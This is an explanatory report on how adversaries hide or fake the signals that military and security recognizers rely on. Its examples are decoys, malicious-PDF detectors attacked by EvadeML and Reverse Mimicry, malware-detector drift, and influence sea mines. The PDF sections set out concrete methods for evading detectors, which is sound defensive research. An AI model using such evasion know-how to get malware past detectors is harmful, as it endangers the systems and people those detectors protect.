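# Which Signals Military and Security AI Can Rely On When Opponents Can Change Them

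## What an opponent can change, and how to judge a signal

Automated recognition uses sensors and software to decide what an object or person is, for example to tell a warship from a fishing boat, a missile launcher from a truck, or a malicious file from a harmless one. Armed forces and security services use it when sensors collect more data than people can look through, or when a weapon has to react faster than a person could. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), a chapter on threats to NATO missions, gives the example of militaries using computer vision in Iraq and Syria to pick out people and objects of interest.

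All such recognition relies on signals, meaning anything measurable about an object or person that helps to classify it, such as heat, shape, sound, motion or the hours at which someone makes phone calls. The recognizer is the sensor and software that turn signals into a class such as "warship". In war and security, the objects belong to an opponent who wants the recognizer to be wrong and can paint them, cool them, switch them off or build copies. How reliable a signal remains after such changes is directly relevant to autonomous recognition, where a machine's result leads to action without a person confirming each case.

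### How a recognizer learns, and what its test score leaves out

Training starts from examples that people have already labeled. Take an army that wants to find missile launchers in aerial images. Its analysts collect a few thousand pictures and mark the ones that show a launcher. Software then reduces each picture to a list of numbers, x₁ to x_d: the length of the vehicle, say, the temperature above its engine, the shade of its paint. In the simplest design the recognizer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a launcher when the total passes a threshold t:

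w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > t

Learning adjusts the weights until the totals fall on the correct side of t for as many of the labeled pictures as possible. A modern neural network stacks many layers of such sums and derives its own measurements from the raw pixels, but it also relies on whatever happened to separate the classes in the examples. The procedure cannot distinguish a property that a launcher needs, such as enough length to carry the missile, from one that it merely had when photographed, such as that year's green paint. If green separates the two groups well, it gets a large weight, and an opponent can remove that signal by painting the launcher brown.

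Developers check the result on labeled pictures that they kept out of the training. In k-fold cross-validation, a common method, they divide the collection into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left over, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2014, spell out what this takes for granted. They split the probability of meeting signals X together with class Y into two factors:

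p(X, Y) = p(Y) · p(X | Y)

p(Y) is how common each class is, and p(X | Y) is what members of the class look like to the sensor. The test score predicts performance in the field only if both stay as they were in the collected data. An opponent can change either one, by altering how many objects of each kind are present or what they look like.

Seasons and new vehicle models also change the signals a recognizer uses, but only an opponent deliberately looks for the changes that will harm it most. Biggio and colleagues note that for ordinary drift, designers should measure how quickly a classifier recovers after a change. When there is an opponent, they want designers to simulate possible changes before deployment and identify the most damaging ones. The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly asks for countermeasure tests.

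*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) treats it as well known in computer science that standard methods perform poorly against attackers who adjust their data. It criticizes many proposed defenses for addressing one specific attack without fully modeling how the attacker adapts. Such attacks take careful preparation, but the philosopher David Danks, in IEEE Spectrum (2020), thinks this will almost certainly not keep them rare against defense systems, because opponents have the time and the means to prepare. Militaries also most want to send machines into enemy-held territory, where the enemy has the most control over what the sensors encounter. Alhajjar makes the same case, largely following Danks, so the two are closer to one argument than to two independent ones.

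An ordinary test is still useful because its score gives a rough upper limit on how well a recognizer will do against crews that try to hide their launchers. A recognizer that misses launchers whose crews do nothing to hide them is unlikely to find hidden ones. But the score doesn't measure how far performance will fall when crews try to hide.

### Hiding and faking

Hiding, which the technical literature calls evasion, means changing a real target so that the recognizer fails to report it, an error known as a miss. Faking, which the literature calls mimicry or spoofing, means giving something else the target's signal so that the recognizer raises a false alarm, reporting a target where there is none. An object built to be taken for a target is a decoy.

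Whether an opponent needs to hide a signal or fake one depends on what the recognizer looks for. Spammers have to hide the signs of spam because that is what a spam filter looks for. Biggio and colleagues mention spammers misspelling typical spam words, and Alhajjar describes attackers who choose words and word counts that the filter accepts. A fingerprint reader looks for the authorized person, so an intruder has to fake that person's fingerprint.

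A signal can be hard to hide but easy to fake, or the reverse, so a claim that it is reliable is incomplete unless it says against which. The heat of a running engine is hard to hide while a vehicle drives, but a small burner in a plywood box may fake it for very little money. Nothing cheap can fake flight at twice the speed of sound, because anything that flies that fast is itself an expensive machine, but the pilot of a real fighter can hide this signal by throttling back.

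Decoys can make a recognizer's reports much less reliable without any change to the real targets, as an invented example shows. An army has 20 launchers in the field. The other side's recognizer reports 90% of them, or 18, plus 1 false alarm, so 18 of its 19 reports are right. The army then sets out 80 good decoys. The recognizer, with its software unchanged, also reports 90% of those, which adds 72 false reports, so only 18 of its 91 reports are right. If the army instead used nets that cut the recognizer's success on real launchers from 90% to 30%, the recognizer would report only 6 of the 20.

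| Invented case | Real launchers reported, of 20 | Other objects reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army does nothing | 18 | 1 | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| It adds 80 good decoys | 18 | 73 | 18 of 91 (20%) |
| It covers the launchers with nets | 6 | 1 | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Decoys leave the share of launchers found at 90%, and nets barely change the share of reports that are correct, so someone who watches only one of these measures can miss an attack. In the terms of Biggio and colleagues, the decoys change the proportions of the classes and the appearance of the class "everything else", which now contains 80 objects with a launcher's shape and heat. The appearance of real launchers stays the same.

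Suppose an attacker fires 20 missiles based on these reports, and one missile is enough to destroy each object. Before the decoys arrived, it would have destroyed 18 launchers. Afterwards, it has to pick 20 of the 91 reports at random, and destroys about four launchers on average.

### Jervis on signals and indices

Governments face the same problem in diplomacy. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked how one state can judge another that has every reason to mislead it. He distinguished signals from indices. A sender can issue a signal, such as a promise to defend an ally, at will. Observers believe that an index, such as a navy that took twenty years to build, is tied to the sender's real capability or character. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes signals as "on the cheap" and indices as too costly, or too much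 a part of what the actor is, to fake. Scholars now speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

Jervis uses "signal" more narrowly than it is used elsewhere in these cases, where it covers everything measurable, including indices. He was also writing about governments and their intentions, whereas a heat sensor over a road only measures heat. His distinction between signals and indices still applies, because it depends on how hard evidence is to fake. An observer can learn something from a measurement when the wrong kind of object could not easily produce it.

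Jervis did not think indices settled the matter, and according to Snyder he also examined how actors manipulate them. An observer might, for instance, estimate an army's size by counting its campfires, which works as an index because soldiers have to cook. A commander who learns of the counting can light more fires without adding soldiers. An index depends partly on what the observer believes, so an opponent who knows which indices the observer trusts knows which ones to produce.

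### Six questions to ask of a signal

Cost, function and belief give most of what one needs to judge a signal, and six questions bring them into a usable form:

1. Does the signal come from a function that the opponent needs?
2. What does hiding it cost the opponent?
3. What does faking it cost?
4. Can the opponent change it faster than the recognizer can relearn it?
5. Would the recognizer's owner notice the change?
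6. What does an error do, and to whom?

The questions about function and the two costs come from published work on adversarial classification and from Jervis. The questions about speed and notice are inferred from the published account of the arms race between attacker and designer, and the one about errors combines cost-sensitive classification with military examples. This report introduces the grouping into six to compare the nine cases that follow.

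A missile launcher has to be long enough for its missile. If a crew cut two meters off the chassis to confuse a recognizer, the vehicle could no longer carry the missile. Length is therefore a conserved feature, meaning one that an opponent cannot change in isolation without losing a function it needs. Biggio and colleagues include this idea in their model of the attacker by assuming that some features can change only together with others, and that a malicious sample must still work after the attacker alters it. Later experiments with malicious PDF files tested the idea directly.

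The judgment that a feature is conserved can be wrong in two ways. First, the opponent may need the function only part of the time. A launcher must produce engine heat to drive, but not while it waits. Second, the recognizer may measure a stand-in for the feature. An overhead camera records a vehicle's outline, which a tarpaulin on a frame can change without changing the vehicle's length. Even a conserved feature protects only against hiding, as the campfires show.

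For the cost of hiding there is a formal treatment. Dalvi and colleagues, whose model appears in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), describe a game between a classifier C and an adversary who turns a signal x into an altered signal A(x). With u for what the adversary gains from a given outcome, and W for the price of the alteration, the adversary picks the changes that maximize

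U = Σ P(x, y) · [ u(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The sum runs over all the signals x and classes y that may occur, each weighted by its probability. For a single object, hiding is worthwhile when the gain from not appearing in the reports is larger than W. Whether a signal is too much trouble to change therefore depends on what is at stake. A spammer gives up if each message costs a few cents more, but a launcher crew that expects a missile will put up with a great deal of trouble. According to the same survey, performance suffers most when the side using the classifier does not know that an adversary is present, or what type it is.

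Faking signals costs money. In the example of the invented launchers, 80 decoys saved about 14 launchers from an attacker with 20 missiles, so they were worth buying as long as each decoy, including transport and upkeep, cost less than about 17% of a launcher. A good decoy has to match every signal the recognizer uses, so each extra signal raises the price, by a lot if the decoy needs a real engine and by very little if it needs only paint.

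Opponents do not always want the exact opposite of what the recognizer's owner wants. A decoy builder may be satisfied if missiles are wasted and not care whether a launcher or two gets hit. This mismatch is the central difficulty in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016). Finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims was still an open problem at the time. Later work also allowed for a defender who is unsure of the attacker's payoff. Owners who claim to know how much an opponent gains from hiding and faking are usually guessing.

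Speed matters because both sides keep adapting. Biggio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the attacker studies the defenses and finds a way around them, and the designer then analyzes the new samples, retrains the classifier and perhaps adds new features. Relearning time is how long the owner takes to notice a changed signal, collect examples, retrain and field the new version. If relearning takes 30 days, the recognizer is up to date two thirds of the time against an opponent who changes the signal every 90 days, and never against one who changes it every 30. Biggio and colleagues claim only that anticipating attacks slows this cycle, by making the opponent work harder to find each new evasion.

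Faster relearning is also risky because new examples come from the field, where the opponent can plant some. Biggio and colleagues list this as a separate class of attack, one that corrupts the learning process. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* reports a more hopeful result, in which a defender who updates the classifier at each step ends up with very little regret, meaning that the total loss is only slightly higher than it would have been under the best fixed choice in hindsight. But that defender receives feedback at every step, while an army that has fired a missile at a shape under a net may wait weeks to learn what it hit, or never find out.

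It is easy to overlook whether a signal's owner would notice that an opponent had changed it, but relearning cannot begin until someone sees that something is wrong. Misses are hard to notice because a launcher that never appeared in the reports leaves no record until it fires. False alarms at least produce something to inspect, though a burned decoy can look like a burned launcher in an aerial photograph. Gradual changes are even harder to notice, and military deceivers have long exploited the fact that observers often overlook small shifts, even when they add up to a large one. Danks adds that some systems save memory and computing power by sorting data on the sensor itself and passing on only the outliers, so the original image that would have revealed the deception may no longer exist.

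Finally, errors differ in their consequences. Alhajjar gives examples of an autonomous weapon mistaking friendly vehicles for enemy ones, and of a recognizer labeling an explosive device a "rock" or an enemy fighter a "bird". Missed threats like the last two put the system owner's troops in danger. A false alarm may only waste a missile on a plywood decoy, or it may kill the people on a bus. An opponent may even want the second kind of false alarm for its political effect. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in a system that only alerts an analyst and intolerable in one that fires.

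Danks recommends having a person review every result where possible, noting that people are mostly immune to the tricks that fool image recognizers. This is true of adversarial patterns, which are printed or painted patterns computed to make software err and which look to a person like strange paint. But a good decoy is designed to fool people as well as software. People also cannot always review the data themselves. Danks's extreme case is the surveillance data behind a decision on nuclear weapons, which almost certainly arrive in volumes that people cannot process unaided.

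### Several sensors, and the one cheap change

The usual advice for countering deception is to consult several independent sources, because each additional one makes the deceiver's job harder. Deception researchers associate this principle with R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked in scientific intelligence during the Second World War. If a decoy has a 50% chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the chances are independent, it has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of fooling all three.

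In the invented launcher example, suppose the attacker adds a heat sensor to its camera. The heat sensor reports 90% of real launchers but only 10% of the decoys, which have no engines. The attacker now counts an object as a launcher only if both sensors report one. About 16 of the 18 launchers that the camera found pass this test, along with about 7 of the 72 decoys, so roughly 70% of the remaining reports are right, up from 20%. (The single stray false alarm makes little difference.) However, the attacker now misses about two launchers that the camera alone would have found.

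That loss follows from the rule for combining the sensors. If both must agree, a decoy has to fool both, but a real launcher can escape detection by hiding from either one. If one report is enough, the launcher must hide from both, but a decoy only has to fool one. Under either rule, adding a sensor makes only decoys or only hiding harder, so the owner has to choose which matters more. A rule such as two out of three reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

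The benefit of a second sensor depends on the two being independent, meaning that the opponent needs a separate change to defeat each one, not that they work differently. Suppose the army puts a cheap burner in each decoy, so that the heat sensor also reports 90% of them. About 65 decoys now pass along with the 16 launchers, so the share of correct reports is back at 20%, and the second sensor still misses two launchers that the first one detected. Hiding can defeat two sensors even more cheaply. Switching off an engine removes its noise at once and its heat within hours, and parking a vehicle in a barn hides it from both a camera and a heat sensor, even though they detect different things. To judge how much protection a set of sensors gives, its owner should count the separate changes an opponent would need to make to defeat them all.

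## Malicious PDF files: features an attacker cannot drop

An attacker who emails a malicious PDF wants the mail server's detector to pass it as harmless. The attacker can change almost anything in the file to avoid detection, as long as it still attacks the computer that opens it. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a detector becomes harder to evade when its training takes account of the parts that the attack needs. The work, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, is still the clearest experiment on the first of the six questions, whether a signal comes from a function the opponent needs.

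### From a PDF to a list of numbers

A PDF consists mostly of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. An object's structural path is the chain of references that leads to it from the file's catalog. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to JavaScript code that runs when someone opens the document. Two of the four detectors in the experiment use such paths as their signals, or features. SL2013 checks for 6,087 common paths and records a 1 for each path the file contains and a 0 for each it lacks. Hidost, its successor, merges paths with similar meanings and uses 961.

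The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content instead. Its 135 features include the file's size, its author field and the number of times certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the measured values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero. All four detectors separate malicious from harmless PDFs almost perfectly when nobody is trying to evade them.

### Attacks on numbers and attacks on files

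Most methods for hardening a recognizer assume an attacker who edits the list of numbers directly, which researchers call a feature-space attack. It starts from the numbers x_M of a malicious file and searches for a list x that minimizes

Q(x) = f(x) + λ · Σ (x_i − x_M,i)²

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which rises as a file appears more malicious. The sum measures how far the attacker has moved from the original file, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. The search is convenient because the researcher never has to build a file.

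The resulting list may describe a file that could not exist, such as one that became smaller after gaining an object. Distance is also a poor measure of how much a change hinders the attacker. Padding a file with useless content can change many numbers without affecting the attack, but deleting one script may disable the attack while changing only one number.

A realizable attack has to produce a PDF that still does damage. The main one in the experiment was EvadeML, which other researchers had developed. It inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF at random, then opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer that logs what a file does. It builds the next round of variants from those that are still malicious but that the detector rates as more harmless. It needs the detector's scores but requires no knowledge of how the detector works.

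To defend a detector, Tong and colleagues attacked it, added the disguised examples to its training data, labeled as malicious, retrained it, and attacked again. They did this once with EvadeML and once with the feature-space attack. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious PDFs held out of the retraining. The table shows how many of those files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attack | Same, but conserved features cannot change |
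|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost (structure) | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R (content, measured values) | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFRate-B (content, zero or not) | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

After feature-space retraining, the structure-based detectors were still seriously vulnerable to EvadeML, which got 38 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. The same retraining stopped EvadeML completely on the content-based detectors. Tong and colleagues conclude that the kind of feature can matter a great deal, but they do not identify the cause, and they call the robustness of the unretrained PDFRate-B one of their great surprises. Recording only whether a value is zero may help, because adding copies of a keyword already in the file raises its count but doesn't change a yes-or-no feature. That can't be the whole explanation, because SL2013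 also uses yes-or-no features and did badly. It has 45 times as many features as PDFRate-B, which gives an attacker many more to change.

### How the conserved features were found

Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features by deleting one object at a time from a malicious PDF, rebuilding the file and running it in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the attack did not depend on that object. If the malicious behavior disappeared, they put an object from a harmless PDF in the same place and ran the file again. The object's path counted as conserved for that file only if both changes stopped the attack.

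Different files needed different paths, so the team merged the results into one list. They dropped a path only if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one. A path that 10 files needed and 29 did not would stay on the list.

This left eight paths for SL2013, seven paths for Hidost, and four features for PDFRate-B. PDFRate-R has none because the method covers only yes-or-no features. Four of the eight SL2013 paths involve JavaScript. Another is /Pages, which harmless PDFs also need.

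A standard statistical method for choosing features missed most of the conserved ones. It penalizes large weights during training, which pushes most weights to zero and keeps the features that best separate malicious files from benign ones. When Tong and colleagues tuned it to keep eight SL2013 features, only three were conserved, and EvadeML easily evaded the resulting detector. The method kept all eight conserved features only when they let it keep 510 in total. It is unlikely to keep /Pages, which barely differs between malicious and benign files, but it may well keep an empty author field, which malware writers can easily fill in.

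The team then repeated the feature-space retraining with one added rule, that the simulated attacker must leave the conserved features as they are:

x_i = x_M,i for every conserved feature i

The detector still uses all of its features, and only the simulated attack changes. This raised SL2013 from 62 to 87 and Hidost from 70 to 100, and it recovered much of the accuracy on ordinary files that was lost with the unrestricted version. A likely reason is that the unrestricted attacker "evades" detection by erasing the script, so retraining makes the detector classify files that contain no attack as malicious.

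Choosing the features by expert judgment was less dependable. When the team protected only the features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 reached 100 but Hidost reached only 53. Each figure is based on 100 files, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 53 and 100 is too large to be due to chance.

### When the attacker finds another route

The test changed one object at a time in existing malicious files, so it can't rule out an attacker who changes several objects together or uses a weakness that none of those files used. Even the common list contains two different places to attach a script, and 14% of the malicious files in the test data did not use JavaScript. A path is conserved only for the attacks on PDF readers that people knew about when they collected the files. An opponent can have fewer alternatives when the function is physical, as with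 a moving ship, which changes the water pressure beneath it.

Two further attacks got files past detectors that relied only on such a list. Reverse Mimicry, an older method, puts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. A substantial share of its files evaded structure-based detectors that used only conserved features, because the script sat on an uncommon path that those detectors do not check. Tong and colleagues designed the second attack, which exploits a flaw in how PDFRate extracts keywords. PDF readers accept certain keywords in an alternative notation that the extraction software did not recognize. The version of PDFRate-B that used only its four conserved features caught none of the files in this attack. The script still ran in both attacks, but the detectors measured only indirect signs of it.

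Detectors that kept all their features but were trained with the conserved ones held fixed did far better. PDFRate-B trained this way still caught 98% of the files with the alternative notation. According to slides from a 2019 talk by Tong and colleagues, a structure-based detector trained with conserved features scored 97% against Reverse Mimicry, compared with 47% for one trained on the plain feature-space attack and 28% for one trained on EvadeML. The team was surprised that the training still helped when the attack bypassed the conserved features, and suggested that these features may be only part of the solution.

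The 28% is also evidence that training on an opponent's latest attack may not protect against a different one. Retraining on EvadeML made the structure-based detectors almost immune to EvadeML. But MalGAN, which disguises malware by adding features typical of harmless files, succeeded every time against most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML and never against those trained with conserved features.

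### The price of using few features

The SL2013 variant that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of the malware at a 4% false alarm rate. A detector that checked only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false alarm rate. If a mail server received 100,000 PDFs, 100 of them malicious, the eight-feature detector would catch 89 of the malicious files and stop about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 46 would be correct. Tong and colleagues call this detector impractical. A short list of hard-to-change signals works better as a limit on the simulated attacker during training than as the detector's only inputs.

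Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) measured the same trade-off on Windows programs with a different kind of feature. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, they argue that an attacker can alter almost any static feature, meaning one measured without running the program, but often only in one direction. For instance, an attacker without the program's source code can easily add sections to it but has trouble removing the functions it imports. If every feature can only go up, and the detector's score never falls when a feature goes up, then adding to a malicious program cannot make it pass as harmless. This rule works for counts but not for proportions, because an attacker can lower the share of one byte value by adding others.

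The team picked 40 features of this kind, while the usual set, EMBER, has several thousand. A neural network built to follow the rule withstood every attack they tried, but it scored a malicious program above a harmless one in only 69% of random pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A random forest, an ordinary method that combines many decision trees, reached 94.6% on the same 40 features and withstood 98.5% of the attacks. With the EMBER features it reached 96.2% but withstood only 81% of the attacks. The choice of features therefore provided most of the protection and lowered accuracy only slightly, while the formal guarantee lowered it a great deal. The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker gets the source code and can remove parts of a program.

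### Which malware features have lasted

A feature that resists an attack today may not stay useful for years. *TIF* (2025), a study of Android malware, calls a feature discriminative if it separates malware from harmless software, and stable if it appears about as often in later samples as in the training data. A training score does not distinguish between these two properties. Detectors learn discriminative features, but the detectors' decline over time suggests that many of these features are not stable.

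The conserved-feature detector raises more false alarms on newer files, a weakness its designers did not test for. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the detector, trained it on the old collection that Tong and colleagues had used, and tested it on about 45,000 files gathered later. It still caught 97.3% of the malware, but its false alarm rate rose from 5.0% to 12.6%, or one harmless file in eight. They attribute this to harmless PDFs having changed faster than malicious ones. Conserved features are tied to what the attacker needs, which does not stop harmless files from changing.

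Liu and colleagues also found the detector weaker against Reverse Mimicry, catching a little over half of the disguised files instead of 97%. Their copy may differ from the original, since they say the conserved features were chosen by expert experience, when an automated procedure found them. Their own proposed detector uses a language model to describe each object in a PDF and a graph of how the objects refer to one another. It caught every Reverse Mimicry file and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the newer harmless PDFs. However, the language model had already processed those newer files, without labels, during its preparation. A version prepared only on the old files caught 42% of the disguised PDFs and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the newer harmless ones.

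A detector may have no features to classify if the program it uses to extract a PDF's contents fails. Liu and colleagues ran six common extraction programs on both collections, about 65,000 files in total, and between 238 and 5,971 files failed, depending on the program. Malicious PDFs often have a malformed structure that PDF readers will still open but extraction programs may be unable to process.

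For detecting Windows malware, what a program does has stayed reliable for longer than what its file looks like. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro language model examine sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs and write detection rules for the suspicious actions it found. They kept the rules that flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs and tested them on malware from the following 12 months. A conventional detector using static features missed under 5% of samples from known malware families for nine months, but about 15% by the end. The rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases, missed between 3% and 7% throughout. An attacker can easily change a file's size or add dummy code, but finding a new way for malware to survive a restart takes work.

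Three conventional learning methods declined in the last six months despite using the same sandbox reports, so behavior alone does not explain the result. Saul and colleagues suspect that those methods learn accidental patterns. In one dataset that other researchers examined, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware, a pattern that a language model would ignore as meaningless. The rules also failed when a program detected the sandbox and did nothing, or when it crashed early. A majority vote among the rules, the language model and the static detector worked best, finding 96.4% of the malware with 0.03% false alarms. Retraining the static detector every month, with expert labels for 1% of the new samples, came close, at 95.8% and 0.08%.

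This tested how well the rules held up over time, using malware from 2019 and 2020 whose makers had never seen them. Some of those samples may have been in the language model's training data, so Saul and colleagues repeated the procedure with malware from 2026 and found a similar detection rate. But they also wrote the new rules from 2026 samples, so the second test doesn't show how long rules last.

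Android data covering 2013 to 2025 are less encouraging. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared static features, sandbox behavior and the pattern of calls between functions in 858,859 apps. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are right. With one widely used learning method, F1 fell from 92 to 36 for static features, from 85 to 25 for behavior and from 92 to 30 for function calls when the training and test apps were separated by the longest gaps instead of coming from the same period. The best combination scored 48 across those gaps, and all the long-gap figures varied widely from year to year. Part of the difference from *Trident* may come from what counts as behavior. The Android features include the internet domains an app contacts and the paths of files it uses, and an attacker can rename both without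 changing what the app does.

Retraining to keep up with such changes does not by itself protect against deliberate hiding. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines a detector that regularly adjusts to new malware using only a few labels. Training it against feature-space attacks gave no protection from a method that rewrites working programs, and training it on rewritten programs left it fully open to feature-space attacks. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training on feature-space attacks could protect against edited files once they held the conserved features fixed.

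## Sea mines: recognizing ships by magnetism, sound and water pressure

An influence mine is a sea mine that explodes when its sensors detect a ship nearby, without the ship touching it. Britain used the first one, a magnetic mine, in July 1918, according to Naval Gazing's *Mine Warfare Part 2* (2017), a post on a naval history blog. Later mines also used sound and the drop in water pressure under a moving hull. Nobody confirms the target before the mine fires, and the people who laid it usually cannot change its settings once in the water. Influence mines are therefore probably the longest-running case of machines recognizing targets autonomously while opponents try to defeat them.

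In *Underwater Stealth* (2006), the US Navy scientist Holmes counts three times as many US ship casualties from mines since 1950 as from all other threats combined. In 1991 an Italian-made Manta mine, which has magnetic and acoustic sensors, damaged the cruiser USS Princeton off Kuwait. Holmes points out that one missed $10,000 mine can sink a $2 billion ship.

Crews try to hide their ships' signals from mines, while minesweepers tow equipment that imitates those signals so that mines explode where they do no harm. A false alarm therefore destroys the mine, whereas a malicious-file detector still works after one.

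### Magnetism

A steel ship is magnetic for two reasons. Months of hammering and welding in one position leave permanent magnetism in the hull, and the steel also distorts the Earth's magnetic field wherever the ship goes. At a distance the ship's field resembles that of a bar magnet, or dipole, whose strength B falls with the cube of the distance r:

B ∝ m / r³

The field of a magnet of strength m falls with the cube of distance, so it is one eighth as strong at twice the distance. A mine that fires when the field reaches a threshold T therefore fires at a distance proportional to the cube root of m/T.

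This makes hiding laborious. Suppose a mine fires at an untreated ship 40 meters away. To halve that distance, the ship's owner has to remove seven eighths of its magnetism, and removing 99% still leaves a firing distance of about 9 meters. A sensor eight times as sensitive turns 20 meters back into 40. (These figures are invented, and the cube rule is accurate only at distances well beyond the ship's length. Close under a long hull the field falls more slowly.)

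Britain needed to know how German magnetic mines worked before it could protect its ships from them. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped one on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, near the mouth of the Thames, and a British navy team took it apart. Early mines of this type contained a magnetized needle that moved in response to the vertical part of a ship's magnetic field. The British countered them by magnetizing ships in the opposite direction, which was called deperming.

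Mine designers then replaced the needle with an induction coil, which responds to changes in the horizontal part of the field, so canceling only the vertical part no longer protected a ship. The coil also let the mine fire when the field began to fall, which usually happens near the propellers, where an explosion does more damage than at the bow. Some navies responded with degaussing coils, electric cables aboard the ship whose current offsets its distortion of the Earth's field. Deperming can't offset this distortion because it changes with the ship's heading and position.

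A current in a cable or a piece of magnetized iron is enough to imitate a ship's magnetic field. Minesweepers towed field generators, and had wooden hulls or degaussing coils so they would not set off the mines themselves. Britain also fitted coils to Wellington bombers and flew them over the water. The National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001), a review of US capabilities, lists several magnetic sweeps that a helicopter can tow, including a magnetized pipe called the Magnetic Orange Pipe.

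Naval Gazing claims that today's sensitive magnetometers have made degaussing ineffective. This is probably overstated, because the US Navy was still developing an improved degaussing system for its minesweepers in 2001. Holmes argues that weaker signals make a ship safer even if mines can still detect it at close range. If only 25 of 100 mines in a field can detect a passing ship, the field is effectively 75% less dense. Holmes worked in the navy division responsible for reducing these signals, so he had reason to be optimistic, but his argument is physically sound as long as the mines' sensitivity stays the same.

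Holmes points out that mines become easier to sweep if the minelayer responds by making them more sensitive. In the example above, an owner who removes seven eighths of a ship's magnetism forces the minelayer to lower the mines' threshold to one eighth to keep the 40-meter firing distance. A minesweeper that fakes a ship's magnetic field at the same strength as before then sets off the mines from twice as far away.

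Some people have proposed strengthening a ship's signals instead, so that mines explode before the ship is close enough to be damaged. Holmes rejects this because modern mines easily avoid firing too early. One way is to wait until the magnetic field starts to fall, as the coil mines did. A ship with amplified signals would also set off mines that would otherwise not have detected it.

### Sound

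Engines, gears and propellers make noise, which travels much farther through water than a ship's magnetic field reaches. Germany introduced acoustic mines during the Second World War. Crews can make a ship quieter by slowing down, and builders can mount its machinery on flexible supports or redesign its propellers. Holmes warns that much of this has to be designed in from the start. Sweden's Visby-class corvettes, small warships with hulls of carbon-fiber plastic, were designed to reduce sound, magnetism and pressure together.

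Until the 1970s, most acoustic mines fired when the noise around them became loud enough, though they had some protection against being set off by distant explosions. A quiet minesweeper could set them off by towing a loud noise-maker. The noise-maker didn't need to sound much like a ship, because the mines measured little more than volume.

Designers responded by building mines that use more of a ship's sound. According to Naval Gazing, some Soviet and Russian mines fire only when they detect an LM2500, the gas turbine standard on US surface warships. An ordinary noise-maker does not set off such a mine, so the minesweeper has to know which sound does and be able to reproduce it. Naval Gazing says that navies gave up sweeping as a practical method against these mines.

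A navy can't easily change the sound of its ships' engines, since refitting a fleet with different engines would take years. But a frigate with both a turbine and diesel engines can cross the minefield on diesel power with the turbine off. Faking an engine's sound is difficult mainly because the minesweeper's crew doesn't know the mine's settings. Once someone recovers a mine and reads its settings, a recording and an underwater loudspeaker might be enough to set off the others.

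This is why the National Research Council wanted naval intelligence to give captured mines more attention. Specialists who take a mine apart can learn its trigger settings and adjust the sweeps to match, although microprocessors have made those settings harder to extract. The mines already in the water cannot adapt to the new sweeps. Their owner has to build or program new ones and lay them, possibly in waters that the enemy now watches, which adds to its relearning time.

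### Water pressure

A moving ship pushes water aside. To someone on board, the water approaches the bow at the ship's own speed, v₁. The hull narrows the passage between the surface and the seabed, so the water has to speed up to v₂ for the same amount to get through. Where water flows faster its pressure is lower, by

pressure drop = ½ρ(v₂² − v₁²)

where ρ is the density of water, about 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter. A pressure mine on the seabed detects this drop.

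Suppose a ship moves at 5 meters per second, or about 10 knots, and the water under its hull speeds up to 5.5 meters per second relative to the ship. The pressure drop is ½ × 1,000 × (30.25 − 25), or about 2.6 kilopascals, which equals the pressure under 27 centimeters of water. If the ship halves its speed, both water speeds halve and the pressure drop falls to a quarter.

| Illustrative ship speed | Water speed under the hull | Pressure drop | Equivalent depth of water | Time to cross a 9 km minefield |
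|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.5 m/s | 2.6 kPa | 27 cm | 30 minutes |
| 2.5 m/s | 2.75 m/s | 0.66 kPa | 7 cm | 1 hour |
| 1.25 m/s | 1.375 m/s | 0.16 kPa | 2 cm | 2 hours |

A ship can therefore hide from a pressure mine by slowing down, without any special equipment. Only its speed through the water matters, so a ship drifting with the current produces a weaker signal than its speed over the seabed would suggest. A slower ship passes the same number of mines, but missiles and drones have longer to hit it, and fewer ships get through each day. Slowing down also makes a ship quieter. Halving its speed halves the rate of change in the magnetic field, which an induction coil measures, but a magnetometer that measures the field directly gives the same peak reading at any speed.

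The pressure signal is partly a conserved feature, like the objects that a malicious PDF needs for its attack. A ship can weaken the signal, but it cannot move through water without changing the pressure to some degree. Similarly, how much air drag slows an object depends partly on its mass, which helps missile defenses tell warheads from decoys.

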